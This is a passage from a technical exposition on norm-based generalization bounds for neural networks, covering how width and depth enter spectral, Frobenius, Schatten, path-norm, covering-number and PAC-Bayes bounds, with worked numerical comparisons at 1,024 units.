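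- The activation must have a kink at zero. More exactly, $\varphi(0)=0$, $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant 1 near zero, and $|\varphi(t)+\varphi(-t)|\ge\alpha t$ for some $\alpha>0$ and all $t$ between 0 and 1. The number of points is then also proportional to $\alpha^2$. The ReLU has $\alpha=1$, and a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by $\beta$ instead of replacing them with zero, has $\alpha=1-\beta$.

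The factor $h$ comes entirely from the nonlinearity. If $\varphi$ were the identity, the network would be a linear predictor with a weight vector of norm at most $aB$, and it could shatter at most $(aBR/\gamma)^2$ points at any width.

### How the ReLU undoes cancellation

Vardi and colleagues explain the factor with a random $h \times h$ matrix whose entries are $\pm1/\sqrt h$, with each sign chosen by a coin flip. Its spectral norm stays near 2 at every width because multiplying it by a vector adds positive and negative terms that mostly cancel.

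Replacing every entry of the matrix by its absolute value makes all entries $1/\sqrt h$, so the matrix stretches any vector with equal entries by a factor of $\sqrt h$. At $h=10{,}000$, this raises the spectral norm from about 2 to 100. Since $\max(0,t)=\tfrac12(t+|t|)$, applying the ReLU to the original entries gives a matrix with a norm of about 50.

The proof uses the same effect to shatter points. For ReLUs it goes as follows.

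1. Take $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of length $R$ at right angles to one another, and a random matrix $V$ of signs with $h$ rows and $N$ columns, where each column has equal numbers of $+1$ and $-1$. For large $h$ and $N$, its spectral norm is about $\sqrt h+\sqrt N$.
2. Set every output weight to $a/\sqrt h$. Given a labelling, choose $W$ so that $Wx_i$ is $t$ times the $i$-th column of $V$ if $x_i$ has label $+1$, and zero if it has label $-1$. This is possible because the inputs are at right angles.
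3. An input labelled $-1$ produces an output of 0. An input labelled $+1$ sends $t$ to half the units and $-t$ to the other half. The ReLU removes the negative half, so the output is $\frac{a}{\sqrt h}\cdot\frac h2\cdot t=\tfrac12at\sqrt h$. Without the ReLU, the two halves would cancel.
4. The spectral norm of $W$ is at most about $t(\sqrt h+\sqrt N)/R$. Choose $t$ to make this equal to $B$. Both output values then differ from their midpoint by

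$$\gamma=\frac{aBR}{4\,(1+\sqrt{N/h})}.$$

The margin depends on $N$ and $h$ only through the ratio $N/h$, so doubling the width doubles the number of points that the class can shatter at the same margin. With $aBR=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the class can shatter about $16h$ points, while linear predictors with the same limits can shatter at most 400.

As with the VC dimension, shattering leads to a gap between training and test error when the distribution picks one of these points uniformly at random. If we subtract the midpoint from the output, some network in the class is right on every training example, with a margin of 0.05, and wrong on every point that the sample missed. With 10,000 examples, the largest gap in the class is therefore about 0.2 percentage points at 100 hidden units, where there are 1,600 points, and 54 percentage points at 1,000 units, where there are 16,000. A uniform convergence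 bound for this class must be at least as large as this gap, so no proof can remove the growth with width.

Nor is the growth any faster than this. For any matrix with $h$ rows and $d$ columns,

$$\|W\|_2\le\|W\|_F\le\sqrt{\min\{h,d\}}\;\|W\|_2.$$

Combined with the Frobenius bound from the previous section, this shows that the class can shatter at most $4\min\{h,d\}(aBR/\gamma)^2$ points. For small $\gamma$ and high $d$, this bound is 64 times the number of points the construction shatters. Vardi and colleagues also connect their theorem to 2021 work by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, which implies that fitting $N$ points generally requires $\|u\|\,\|W\|_2$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{N/h}$. The construction shows that a product of this order is enough for some sets of $N$ points.

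With a fixed limit on the spectral norm, the bound stops growing with width once $h$ reaches $d$. If $h=d=1{,}024$, a spectral norm of 1 allows a Frobenius norm of up to 32, and the bound then requires 1,024 times as many examples as it would for a Frobenius norm of 1. For MNIST's 784 pixels, the Frobenius norm is at most 28 times the spectral norm, so with $a=B=R=1$ and 60,000 examples the complexity is at most 0.23 at any width. A spectral limit therefore replaces the dependence on width with a dependence on the input dimension $d$, but this helps only if the spectral norm stays small. Under Kaiming initialization, the spectral norm is about $\sqrt2\,(1+\sqrt{h/d})$, which grows like $\sqrt h$ once the layer is much wider than the input.

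### Frobenius limits for other activations

Limiting the Frobenius norm does remove the width, and not only for ReLUs. The earlier proof moved the length of each weight vector outside the ReLU, which works only for homogeneous activations. Vardi and colleagues found a way around this for any element-wise activation $\varphi$ with Lipschitz constant $\ell$ and $\varphi(0)=0$. They write the weight vector of a unit as $sv$, where $v$ has length 1, and define

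$$\psi_s(z)=\frac{\varphi(sz)}{s},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \varphi(sv\cdot x)=s\,\psi_s(v\cdot x).$$

Multiplying the input by $s$ and dividing the output by $s$ doesn't change the Lipschitz constant, so $\psi_s$ also has constant $\ell$. The squared lengths $s^2$ sum to at most $B^2$, where $B$ now bounds $\|W\|_F$. As before, the worst case puts the whole $B^2$ on the best single unit, so the sum over $h$ units disappears.

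What remains is a supremum over $v$ and over the different functions $\psi_s$. Vardi and colleagues enlarge it to all functions with Lipschitz constant $\ell$ that pass through the origin, and use a theorem of Golowich and colleagues to bound the result. There are infinitely many such functions, but not many that differ noticeably. To approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the interval from $-R$ to $R$ within $\varepsilon$, about $3^{2R/\varepsilon+1}$ zigzag lines are enough, because on each short step a line only has to go up, go down or stay level. The final bound on the complexity is

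$$c\,\frac{aBR\,\ell\,\big(1+(\ln n)^{3/2}\big)}{\sqrt n}$$

for some universal constant $c$. For 60,000 examples, $(\ln n)^{3/2}$ is about 36, and the theorem leaves $c$ unspecified. So it shows how the complexity grows but gives no useful number for a trained network. Apart from the logarithm, nobody can improve it as a bound on Rademacher complexity, because the class for $\varphi(z)=\ell z$ contains all linear predictors of length $aB\ell$.

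For norm limits to remove the dependence on width, the activation has to act on each unit separately. *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (Daniely and Granot, 2022) constructs an activation that acts on all the hidden units at once, has Lipschitz constant 32, and lets the class shatter a number of points proportional to $h$. The output weights and inputs have length at most 1, and the hidden weights lie within a Frobenius distance of $\sqrt{2d}$ from a fixed matrix. The result holds for every $d\ge20$ and for widths from $d$ up to order $e^d$. With an element-wise activation and the same limits, the number of examples needed would be of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors. The activation was built only for the proof, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens with common operations that mix units.

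There is also reason to expect training to favour small Frobenius norms. Vardi and colleagues cite results showing that, with homogeneous activations, gradient methods that minimize the logistic loss without a penalty tend toward networks with a small sum of squared weights, $\|u\|^2+\|W\|_F^2$. Like weight decay, this favours a small value of the product in the bound, $\|u\|\,\|W\|_F$.

It is unclear how good the Frobenius bound is when the number of inputs is fixed. In that case Vardi and colleagues show that ReLU networks can shatter at least about

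$$\min\Big\{hd,\ \frac{aBR}{\gamma}\sqrt d\Big\}$$

points, up to logarithms, provided that this is larger than a constant times $d$. The upper bound is of order $(aBR/\gamma)^2$. With 784 inputs and $aBR/\gamma=100$, these are 2,800 and 10,000, with constants and logarithms dropped. They don't know which is closer to the truth, but neither number grows with width once $h$ is at least 4.

### Between the spectral and the Frobenius norm

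The spectral and Frobenius norms belong to one family. The singular values $s_1,s_2,\dots$ of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. For $p\ge1$, the Schatten $p$-norm is

$$\Big(\sum_i s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $p$ is only an index, not the number of parameters. With $p=2$ the formula gives the Frobenius norm, and as $p$ goes to infinity it gives the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. Golowich and colleagues consider networks in which the $j$-th weight matrix has a Schatten $p$-norm of at most $M_j$. For a suitable choice of data and of a loss with Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, they show that the complexity is at least of order

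$$\frac{R\,\prod_jM_j}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;h^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/p)}.$$

The factor $h^{1/2-1/p}$ is the largest Frobenius norm that a Schatten $p$-norm limit of 1 allows. A matrix with $h$ equal singular values $s$ reaches it, because its Schatten norm is $sh^{1/p}$ and its Frobenius norm is $sh^{1/2}$. At $h=10{,}000$, the factor is 1 for $p=2$, about 4.6 for $p=3$, 10 for $p=4$ and 100 for the spectral norm ($p=\infty$).

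This is a lower bound on Rademacher complexity. The construction needs vector outputs and, for more than one weight matrix, an activation that mixes units, so it doesn't apply to ordinary ReLU networks. The shattering theorem does apply to them. A matrix with at most $h$ nonzero singular values and a spectral norm of at most $B/h^{1/p}$ has a Schatten $p$-norm of at most $B$. Substituting $B/h^{1/p}$ for $B$ in the theorem gives a number of shattered points proportional to $h^{1-2/p}(aBR/\gamma)^2$, as long as this exceeds a constant times $h$.

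Golowich and colleagues conclude that no limit with $p>2$ can give bounds independent of network size. For one hidden layer of ReLUs, this is true only of bounds that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. On $n$ examples, only the action of $W$ on the span of the $n$ inputs matters, and this part of $W$ has at most $n$ nonzero singular values. If its Schatten $p$-norm is at most $B$, its Frobenius norm is at most $Bn^{1/2-1/p}$, so the Frobenius bound limits the complexity to $2aBR/n^{1/p}$ at any width. For $p=4$ and $aBR=1$, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes 160,000 examples, compared with 400 under a Frobenius limit. Under a spectral norm limit, the bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

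Recent work has moved toward small $p$, and *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) uses values between 0 and 1. As $p$ approaches 0, the sum of $s_i^p$ approaches the rank, the number of nonzero singular values. The dependence on width then returns, because a low-rank matrix still has free entries in every row. In this limit, as Nong and Ledent describe it, each matrix contributes its larger dimension times its rank. With 10,000 hidden units, 784 inputs and a hidden matrix of rank 10, the total is 110,000, compared with 7.85 million parameters, but it still grows in proportion to $h$. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), trained networks seem to have low rank in the features they compute, not in their weights, so limiting the rank of the weights may not capture the relevant kind of simplicity.

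### Smooth activations

The lower bound for spectral limits fails if the activation has no kink. Suppose that $\varphi(z)=\sum_{j\ge1}c_jz^j$ for all $|z|\le BR$, and let $\tilde\varphi(z)=\sum_j|c_j|z^j$. If this sum converges at $BR$, Vardi and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most

$$\frac{a\,\tilde\varphi(BR)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ limits only the spectral norm. There is no $h$ and no $d$.

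For units that square their input, the proof is short. Write $w_k$ for the weights of unit $k$ and let $Z=\sum_i\sigma_i\,x_ix_i^\top$.

1. The random-sign sum for unit $k$ is $\sum_i\sigma_i(w_k\cdot x_i)^2=w_k^\top Zw_k$, which is the $k$-th diagonal entry of $WZW^\top$.
2. The best output weights of length $a$ turn these $h$ sums into $a$ times the length of the diagonal. That is at most $a\|WZW^\top\|_F$, because the Frobenius norm also counts the other entries.
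3. Multiplying by $W$ on either side increases a Frobenius norm by a factor of at most $\|W\|_2$. The total is therefore at most $aB^2\|Z\|_F$, and the width has disappeared.
4. The signs make the cross terms in $\|Z\|_F^2$ average to zero, as for linear predictors. So $\|Z\|_F$ is at most $R^2\sqrt n$ on average, and the complexity is at most $aB^2R^2/\sqrt n$.

The shattering construction fails because it needs $\varphi(t)+\varphi(-t)$ to be proportional to $t$. For the square activation, this sum is $2t^2$. The sign matrix $V$ has spectral norm at least $\sqrt{\max\{h,N\}}$, so the spectral limit requires $t$ to be at most $BR/\sqrt{\max\{h,N\}}$. The output at a point labelled $+1$ is $at^2\sqrt h$, which is therefore at most $aB^2R^2/\sqrt N$ at any width. For an odd activation such as the error function, the sum is zero.

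The price is a steep dependence on the norms. For a polynomial of degree $k$, $\tilde\varphi(BR)$ grows like $(BR)^k$. Vardi and colleagues also consider a smoothed ReLU with a sharpness parameter $r$, which approaches the ReLU as $r$ grows. Their estimate is

$$\tilde\varphi(BR)\le\frac{BR}2+\frac{r(BR)^2}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{(rBR)^2}.$$

At $BR=1$ this is 2.0 for $r=1$, 62 for $r=2$ and about 13,700 for $r=3$. The value for $r=2$ is larger than the factor of 28 that separates the norms on MNIST. The same calculation for GELU, whose power series converges everywhere, gives at most 1.2 at $BR=1$ but 325 at $BR=3$. The power series for the hyperbolic tangent activation converges only below $\pi/2$, so the theorem covers it only for small $BR$. Vardi and colleagues leave open which activations allow width-free bounds and whether the exponential growth is necessary.

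### Convolutional layers

Spectral limits can also be enough for ReLUs if the units share weights. In a convolutional layer, each hidden unit applies the same filter to its own patch of the input, so $h$ is the number of patches. The rows of $W$ all contain this filter, in different positions. With an ordinary output layer on top, Vardi and colleagues bound the complexity by

$$\frac{\sqrt{2O}\;aBR\,\ell}{\sqrt n},$$

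where $O$ is the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate. With 3-by-3 patches that move one pixel at a time, $O$ is 9. On a 28-by-28 image there are 676 patches, and on a 1,000-by-1,000 image nearly a million, but $\sqrt{2O}$ is 4.2 for both.

The Frobenius norm of such a matrix still grows like $\sqrt h$, since every row has the same norm as the filter, so the earlier bound would grow too. The new proof instead uses the fact that the filter's norm is at most the spectral norm of the matrix, as is true of any row. It also uses the fact that the squared norms of an image's patches add up to at most $O$ times the squared norm of the image, so for a fixed $O$ this bound doesn't grow with the number of patches. The shattering construction needs $h$ rows of independent random signs, which a shared filter can't provide. Vardi and colleagues don't know whether the factor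 $O$ is necessary.

If the network outputs the maximum over all patches instead of a weighted sum, the number of examples needed depends on width again, but only logarithmically. The upper bound is of order $(BR/\gamma)^2\log h$, ignoring logarithms of $n$, and Vardi and colleagues construct networks that shatter $\tfrac14(BR/\gamma)^2\log_2h$ points.

For example, a 3-by-3 image has four 2-by-2 patches, so $\log_2h=2$ and the network should shatter two images. The first image has a single bright pixel in the middle of the bottom row, and the second has one in the middle of the right column. The filter has a single 1 and three zeros. If the 1 is in the bottom row of the filter, some patch lines it up with the first image's pixel, and the output is 1. If it is in the top row, no patch can line them up, because the top row of a patch never reaches the bottom row of the image, and the output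 is 0. In the same way, the column of the 1 determines the output on the second image. The four positions of the 1 therefore produce all four labellings. Each additional axis adds one image and doubles the number of patches. This construction needs more input coordinates than hidden units, so the logarithm might be avoidable for ordinary images.

### Norm limits compared

In this table, the length of $u$ is also limited, except for the path norm, which already includes $u$, and for max-pooling, which has no output weights.

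| Limit on the hidden weights | How the number of examples needed grows with width | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm, ReLU | In proportion to $h$, until $h$ reaches $d$ | Yes, for high input dimension |
| Schatten $p$-norm with $p>2$, ReLU | Like $h^{1-2/p}$, up to a width of order $(aBR/\gamma)^p$ | Yes, for high input dimension |
| Frobenius norm, element-wise Lipschitz activation | No growth | Yes, up to logarithms, for high input dimension; open for fixed dimension |
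| Path norm, ReLU | No growth | Yes for Rademacher complexity, up to a constant |
| Spectral norm, activation with a suitable power series | No growth | For the identity; open for most others |
| Spectral norm, convolution with a linear output | No growth if the overlap $O$ is fixed | Open whether $O$ is needed |
| Spectral norm, convolution with max-pooling | Like $\log h$ | Yes, up to logarithms of $n$, for input dimension above $h$ |

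## Extending weight-size bounds to deep networks

The bound for a deep network contains the product of the layers' norms, so any effect of the width $h$ on each norm compounds with depth. Under Kaiming initialization, the Frobenius bound grows like $\sqrt h$ with one hidden layer and like $h^{3/2}$ with three. Most work on bounds for deep networks has focused on removing other factors or replacing most of the Frobenius norms with smaller spectral norms.

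Write a network with $L$ layers, counting the output layer, as

$$f(x)=W_L\,\varphi(W_{L-1}\,\varphi(\cdots\varphi(W_1x))).$$

Each of the $L-1$ hidden layers has $h$ units, and $W_L$ has a single row, which plays the part of the output weights $u$.

### Peeling

Suppose each $W_\ell$ has Frobenius norm at most $M_\ell$. Peeling bounds the complexity of this class in terms of the complexity of a class with one fewer layer, and repeats this step until only the inputs are left. Let $g(x)$ be the output of layer $L-2$ after its ReLU.

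1. For given signs, the best output weights turn the random-sign sum into $M_L\,\big\|\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(W_{L-1}g(x_i))\big\|$.
2. As with one hidden layer, the worst case puts the whole Frobenius norm of $W_{L-1}$ on a single unit. This leaves $M_LM_{L-1}\big|\sum_i\sigma_i\varphi(v\cdot g(x_i))\big|$ for some $v$ of length 1, and the width has disappeared.
3. The contraction lemma removes the ReLU, but only after a factor of 2 has paid for dropping the absolute value. The best $v$ then gives $2M_LM_{L-1}\big\|\sum_i\sigma_i g(x_i)\big\|$.

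The last expression has the same form as the first, with one layer fewer. After $L-1$ rounds,

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac{2^{L-1}R\prod_{\ell}M_\ell}{\sqrt n}.$$

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* proves this for a whole family of norms. If the limits apply to the length of each unit's weight vector instead of the whole matrix, the bound is multiplied by $\sqrt h$ for every hidden layer.

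The factor $2^{L-1}$ is 512 for ten layers, and Golowich and colleagues show with a simple example that it overstates the complexity of some deep classes. If each hidden layer has one unit, the later layers only multiply a single ReLU's output by constants. With the product of the norms fixed, such a network can represent no more functions with 100 layers than with two.

### From $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$

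The factor of 2 in the contraction step is generally unavoidable, so Golowich and colleagues change where it appears. Let $A$ be the random-sign sum for the best function in the class, so that $n\hat{\mathcal R}_S=\mathbb E[A]$. For any $\lambda>0$, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential, and therefore

$$n\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda A}\big].$$

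Peeling also works inside the exponential. There the norm limits multiply the exponent, while the factors of 2 stay in front of the expectation. With $M=\prod_\ell M_\ell$ and $Z=M\,\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$, the result is

$$n\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac1\lambda\ln\big(2^L\,\mathbb E[e^{\lambda Z}]\big)=\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E[e^{\lambda Z}].$$

The logarithm has turned $2^L$ into a term proportional to $L$. The mean of $Z$ is at most $MR\sqrt n$, by the random-walk calculation for linear predictors. Flipping one sign changes $Z$ by at most $2MR$, so $Z$ stays close to its mean, and the last term is at most $MR\sqrt n+\lambda M^2R^2n/2$. A large $\lambda$ makes the first term small but raises this one. The best choice, $\lambda=\sqrt{2L\ln2}/(MR\sqrt n)$, gives

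$$\hat{\mathcal R}_S\le\frac{\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\,R\prod_\ell M_\ell}{\sqrt n}.$$

For two layers the factor in front is 2.7, slightly worse than the 2 from plain peeling. For three layers it is 3.0 instead of 4, and for ten it is 4.7 instead of 512.

*On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) often removes even the $\sqrt L$. The norm of the first $\ell$ layers' output is at most $R$ times the product of their spectral norms, which may be far smaller than the product of their Frobenius norms. The random-sign sum then fluctuates less than the earlier proof allows, so Sellke peels in blocks, with a new $\lambda$ for each block. The new factor is $15\sqrt{q_0+q_1+\cdots+q_{L-1}}$, where $q_\ell$ is the product of the spectral-to-Frobenius ratios of the first $\ell$ layers and $q_0=1$. If every ratio is 1/16, the sum is about 1.07 at any depth. Because of the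 constant 15, though, the new bound in this example is smaller than the old one only beyond about 150 layers.

All of these bounds still contain the product of the Frobenius norms. A network with 1,024 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 units and one output has three square weight matrices. Under Kaiming initialization, each has about a million entries with variance $2/1{,}024$, so its Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt{2{,}048}\approx45$. The product of these three norms is about 93,000, and multiplying by the norm of the output weights, about 1.4, gives 131,000. With 60,000 examples, inputs of length 1 and a margin threshold of 1, the $\sqrt L$ bound on the gap is about 3,600.

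### A bound with no width or depth

Golowich and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the network at all, provided that the norms are suitably limited. Let $\Gamma$ be a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $1/\gamma$, the complexity of the losses is at most of order

$$\frac{R\prod_\ell M_\ell}{\gamma}\,\min\left\{\frac{(\ln n)^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln\big(\prod_\ell M_\ell/\Gamma\big)}}{n^{1/4}},\ \sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\},$$

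where each logarithm counts as at least 1.

The proof uses the fact that a matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm. Suppose the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most 10 times the product of their spectral norms. Then at least one of the first 100 layers has a weight matrix whose Frobenius norm is at most $10^{1/100}\approx1.023$ times its spectral norm. The squares of that matrix's singular values, excluding the largest, add up to less than 5% of the square of the largest, so the matrix is close to rank 1. Replacing it with a rank-1 matrix changes the network's output only a little.

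The output of a rank-1 matrix is determined by a single number, so the layers after it compute a Lipschitz function of one variable, however many there are. The class of all such functions has limited complexity, so the bound's dependence on depth comes only from the layers before the replaced matrix. Searching more layers for the matrix to replace gives a better approximation but leaves a deeper network to bound. The best tradeoff is to search on the order of $\sqrt n$ layers, which gives the slow rate $n^{-1/4}$.

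This bound is independent of size only if the product of the Frobenius norms, and its ratio to $\Gamma$, stay below a constant as the network grows. Golowich and colleagues call this assumption "quite restrictive in practice", because the product is at least $2^L$ if every Frobenius norm is at least 2. In the example, each square matrix has a Frobenius norm of 45. With 60,000 examples and constants dropped, the depth-free term is smaller than $\sqrt{L/n}$ only for networks with more than about 8,900 layers.

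### Multiplying spectral norms instead

The square matrices in the example have spectral norms of only about $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$, at any width. As the shattering construction for one hidden layer showed, spectral norms alone can't remove the width. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, therefore multiply the spectral norms and add a correction. Let $\|W\|_{\mathrm{row}}$ be the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W$. They define the spectral complexity of a network, measured from zero, as

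$$C=\prod_{\ell=1}^L\|W_\ell\|_2\;\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_\ell\|_{\mathrm{row}}}{\|W_\ell\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With high probability, every network has true error at most $\hat E_\gamma(f)$ plus a term of order $RC/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, up to logarithmic factors in $n$ and the largest layer size. The theorem holds for any number of classes, and that number doesn't appear in the bound.

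The proof uses covering numbers. A cover of a class at scale $\varepsilon$ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them on the sample. The covering number is the size of the smallest cover.

1. **Cover one layer.** The outputs of an $h\times h$ layer on the sample are a weighted average of $2h^2$ fixed building blocks, one for each weight and sign. Drawing $k$ blocks at random in proportion to their weights and averaging them gives a squared error that shrinks like $1/k$. So some choice of $k$ blocks is a good approximation, and there are at most $(2h^2)^k$ choices. The required $k$ depends on the row lengths, the inputs and the precision, but not on the number of blocks. In the logarithm of the covering number, $k\ln(2h^2)$, the width therefore appears only inside a logarithm.
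2. **Pass the error on.** Each later layer stretches an error by at most its spectral norm, and the ReLU doesn't increase it. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add.
3. **Divide up the precision.** If layer $\ell$ contributes an error $\delta_\ell$ to the final output, its cover has a logarithm proportional to $c_\ell^2/\delta_\ell^2$, where $c_\ell$ is its ratio of row lengths to spectral norm. For a fixed total error, the sum of these logarithms is smallest when $\delta_\ell$ is proportional to $c_\ell^{2/3}$. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ in $C$ come from this step.
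4. **Combine the scales.** A standard result, Dudley's entropy integral, turns covering numbers at many scales into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

This bound does not multiply Frobenius norms, but it still grows with width because it sums the lengths of the rows. In the example, each row of a square matrix has a length of about 1.41, so the lengths of the 1,024 rows add up to 1,448. Dividing by the spectral norm gives 512, or $h/2$.

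To test whether $C$ at least rises with the difficulty of the task, Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The training margins looked similar in the two runs, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of the spectral norms kept growing after the gap had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The normalized margins on CIFAR-100 with true labels were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels, although the network generalized only in the first case. The comparisons varied the data, the labels and the weight decay, but not the width.

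### The PAC-Bayes theorem

A bound of nearly the same form follows from adding noise to the weights. The PAC-Bayes theorem concerns a network chosen at random from a distribution $Q$, which may depend on the data. It compares $Q$ with a distribution $P$, called the prior, which someone fixed before seeing the data. Write $w$ for the list of all trained weights, and let $Q$ be the distribution of $w+U$, where $U$ is random noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all such $Q$ at once,

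$$\mathbb E_U\big[E(f_{w+U})\big]\le\mathbb E_U\big[\hat E(f_{w+U})\big]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2n/\delta)\big)}{n-1}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average, over draws from $Q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's likelihood under $Q$ to its likelihood under $P$. If $P$ gives equal probability to each function in a finite class and $Q$ always picks the same one, the divergence is $\ln|\mathcal H|$, the complexity term of the finite-class bound. If $Q$ and $P$ are Gaussians centred at $w$ and at zero, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. More noise (a larger $\sigma$) therefore makes the bound smaller, as long as the network still performs well with the noise added.

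Dziugaite and Roy evaluated a PAC-Bayes bound numerically for noisy networks. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, use the theorem to derive a formula for the network without noise. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every allowed input. Margins then change by less than $\gamma/2$. An example that the original network gets wrong has a noisy margin below $\gamma/2$, and a training example with a noisy margin below $\gamma/2$ had a margin below $\gamma$ to begin with. Applying the theorem to margins below $\gamma/2$ gives

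$$E(f_w)\le\hat E_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

### Where the noise brings in the width

It remains to find how much noise the network tolerates.

1. Rescale the layers so that all have the same spectral norm $\beta$. For ReLUs this doesn't change the function, and $\beta^L$ equals the product of the original spectral norms.
2. Let $U_\ell$ be the noise on layer $\ell$, with spectral norm at most $\beta/L$. Its effect passes through the other layers, each of which stretches it by at most $\beta(1+1/L)$. Since $(1+1/L)^L<e$, the output changes by at most $eR\beta^{L-1}\sum_\ell\|U_\ell\|_2$.
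3. If $U_\ell$ is an $h\times h$ matrix of Gaussian noise, its spectral norm exceeds $t$ with probability at most $2he^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}$. Summing over $L$ layers and setting the result to one half gives $t=\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$.
4. The output change must stay below $\gamma/4$, so the largest noise the proof allows is
$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{4eRL\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}}.$$
5. The divergence is therefore
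$$\frac{\sum_\ell\|W_\ell\|_F^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{16e^2R^2L^2}{\gamma^2}\;h\ln(4Lh)\;\prod_\ell\|W_\ell\|_2^2\;\sum_\ell\frac{\|W_\ell\|_F^2}{\|W_\ell\|_2^2}.$$

Width enters in step 3. The noise has the same standard deviation on every weight, and a wider layer has more weights, so the total stretch of the noise grows unless $\sigma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{h\ln h}$. The divergence contains $1/\sigma^2$ and so grows like $h\ln h$, even if all the norms stay fixed. (The prior can't depend on $\beta$, so the full proof uses a series of values for $\beta$, which makes the constant somewhat larger.)

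Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, separate this step from the rest of the proof in their work on classifying textures. They centre the prior on weights chosen without the training data and consider all networks within a distance $r$ of them. Suppose that every such network's scores change by less than $\gamma/4$ whenever the noise on each layer has spectral norm at most $\tau$. Then $\sigma=\tau/\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$, and the divergence is at most

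$$\frac{r^2\,h\ln(4Lh)}{\tau^2}.$$

For 1,024 units and four layers, $\sigma$ is $\tau/141$. The inequality in step 3 is loose here, because the spectral norm of square Gaussian noise is about $2\sigma\sqrt h$, or $64\sigma$. A sharper inequality would remove the logarithm and make the divergence about five times smaller, but the factor $h$ would remain.

Letting the noise differ from weight to weight could tighten the bound. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) name both the equal noise and the spectral-norm inequality as weaknesses of the 2017 proof. They choose the noise that minimizes the divergence while keeping the outputs stable, so weights with little effect on the output get more noise. They report bounds comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones.

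### The bounds compared at 1,024 units

The PAC-Bayes bound contains $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F/\|W\|_2$ where the covering bound contains $\|W\|_{\mathrm{row}}/\|W\|_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the row lengths of a matrix with $h$ rows add up to at most $\sqrt h\,\|W\|_F$. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, their covering bound is therefore never larger than the PAC-Bayes bound, up to logarithms. It is much smaller if a few rows contain most of the weight. Under Kaiming initialization all rows have about the same length, so this advantage disappears. Here $\sqrt h$ is 32 and the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio is 16, so their product is again 512.

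The next table applies the bounds to networks with 1,024 inputs, one output and different numbers of hidden layers, all at their initial weights. Dividing an entry by $\sqrt n$, which is about 245 for 60,000 examples, gives a bound on the gap at $R=\gamma=1$. The table leaves out constants, logarithms and peeling's $\sqrt L$. The last column gives $\sqrt{pL}$, the corresponding value for parameter counting.

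| Hidden layers | Frobenius product | Spectral norms and row lengths | PAC-Bayes | Parameter counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2,100 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 16,600 | 24,600 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 131,000 | 86,000 | 114,000 | 3,500 |
| 10 | $5\times10^{16}$ | $7.5\times10^8$ | $8.3\times10^8$ | 10,700 |

The Frobenius bound is by far the smallest for one hidden layer and by far the largest for ten, since each extra layer multiplies it by 45. An extra layer multiplies the product of the spectral norms by only 2.8. Parameter counting gives the smallest value in every row with more than one hidden layer. With all its constants included, the PAC-Bayes bound for three hidden layers and 60,000 examples is about 170,000.

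The spectral bounds also grow at least as fast with width as the parameter-counting bound. If the input and all hidden layers double in size, both spectral columns and the last column roughly double. For three hidden layers, the same doubling raises the Frobenius product by a factor of 2.8.

A product of spectral norms describes the worst case for every layer at once, which is part of the problem. For three hidden layers the product is 32, so an input of length 1 could produce an output of up to 32, but typical outputs at initialization are about 0.04.

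Even without this problem, the gain would be limited. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the most favourable case, in which the product of the spectral norms times $R/\gamma$ is about 1. Their bound then beats parameter counting only if the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio of the layers is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$. In the example with three hidden layers, the ratio and $\sqrt{h/L}$ are both 16. For the ratio to be much smaller, the weight matrices must be close to low rank, meaning that they stretch vectors strongly in only a few directions.

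### Networks with low-rank weights

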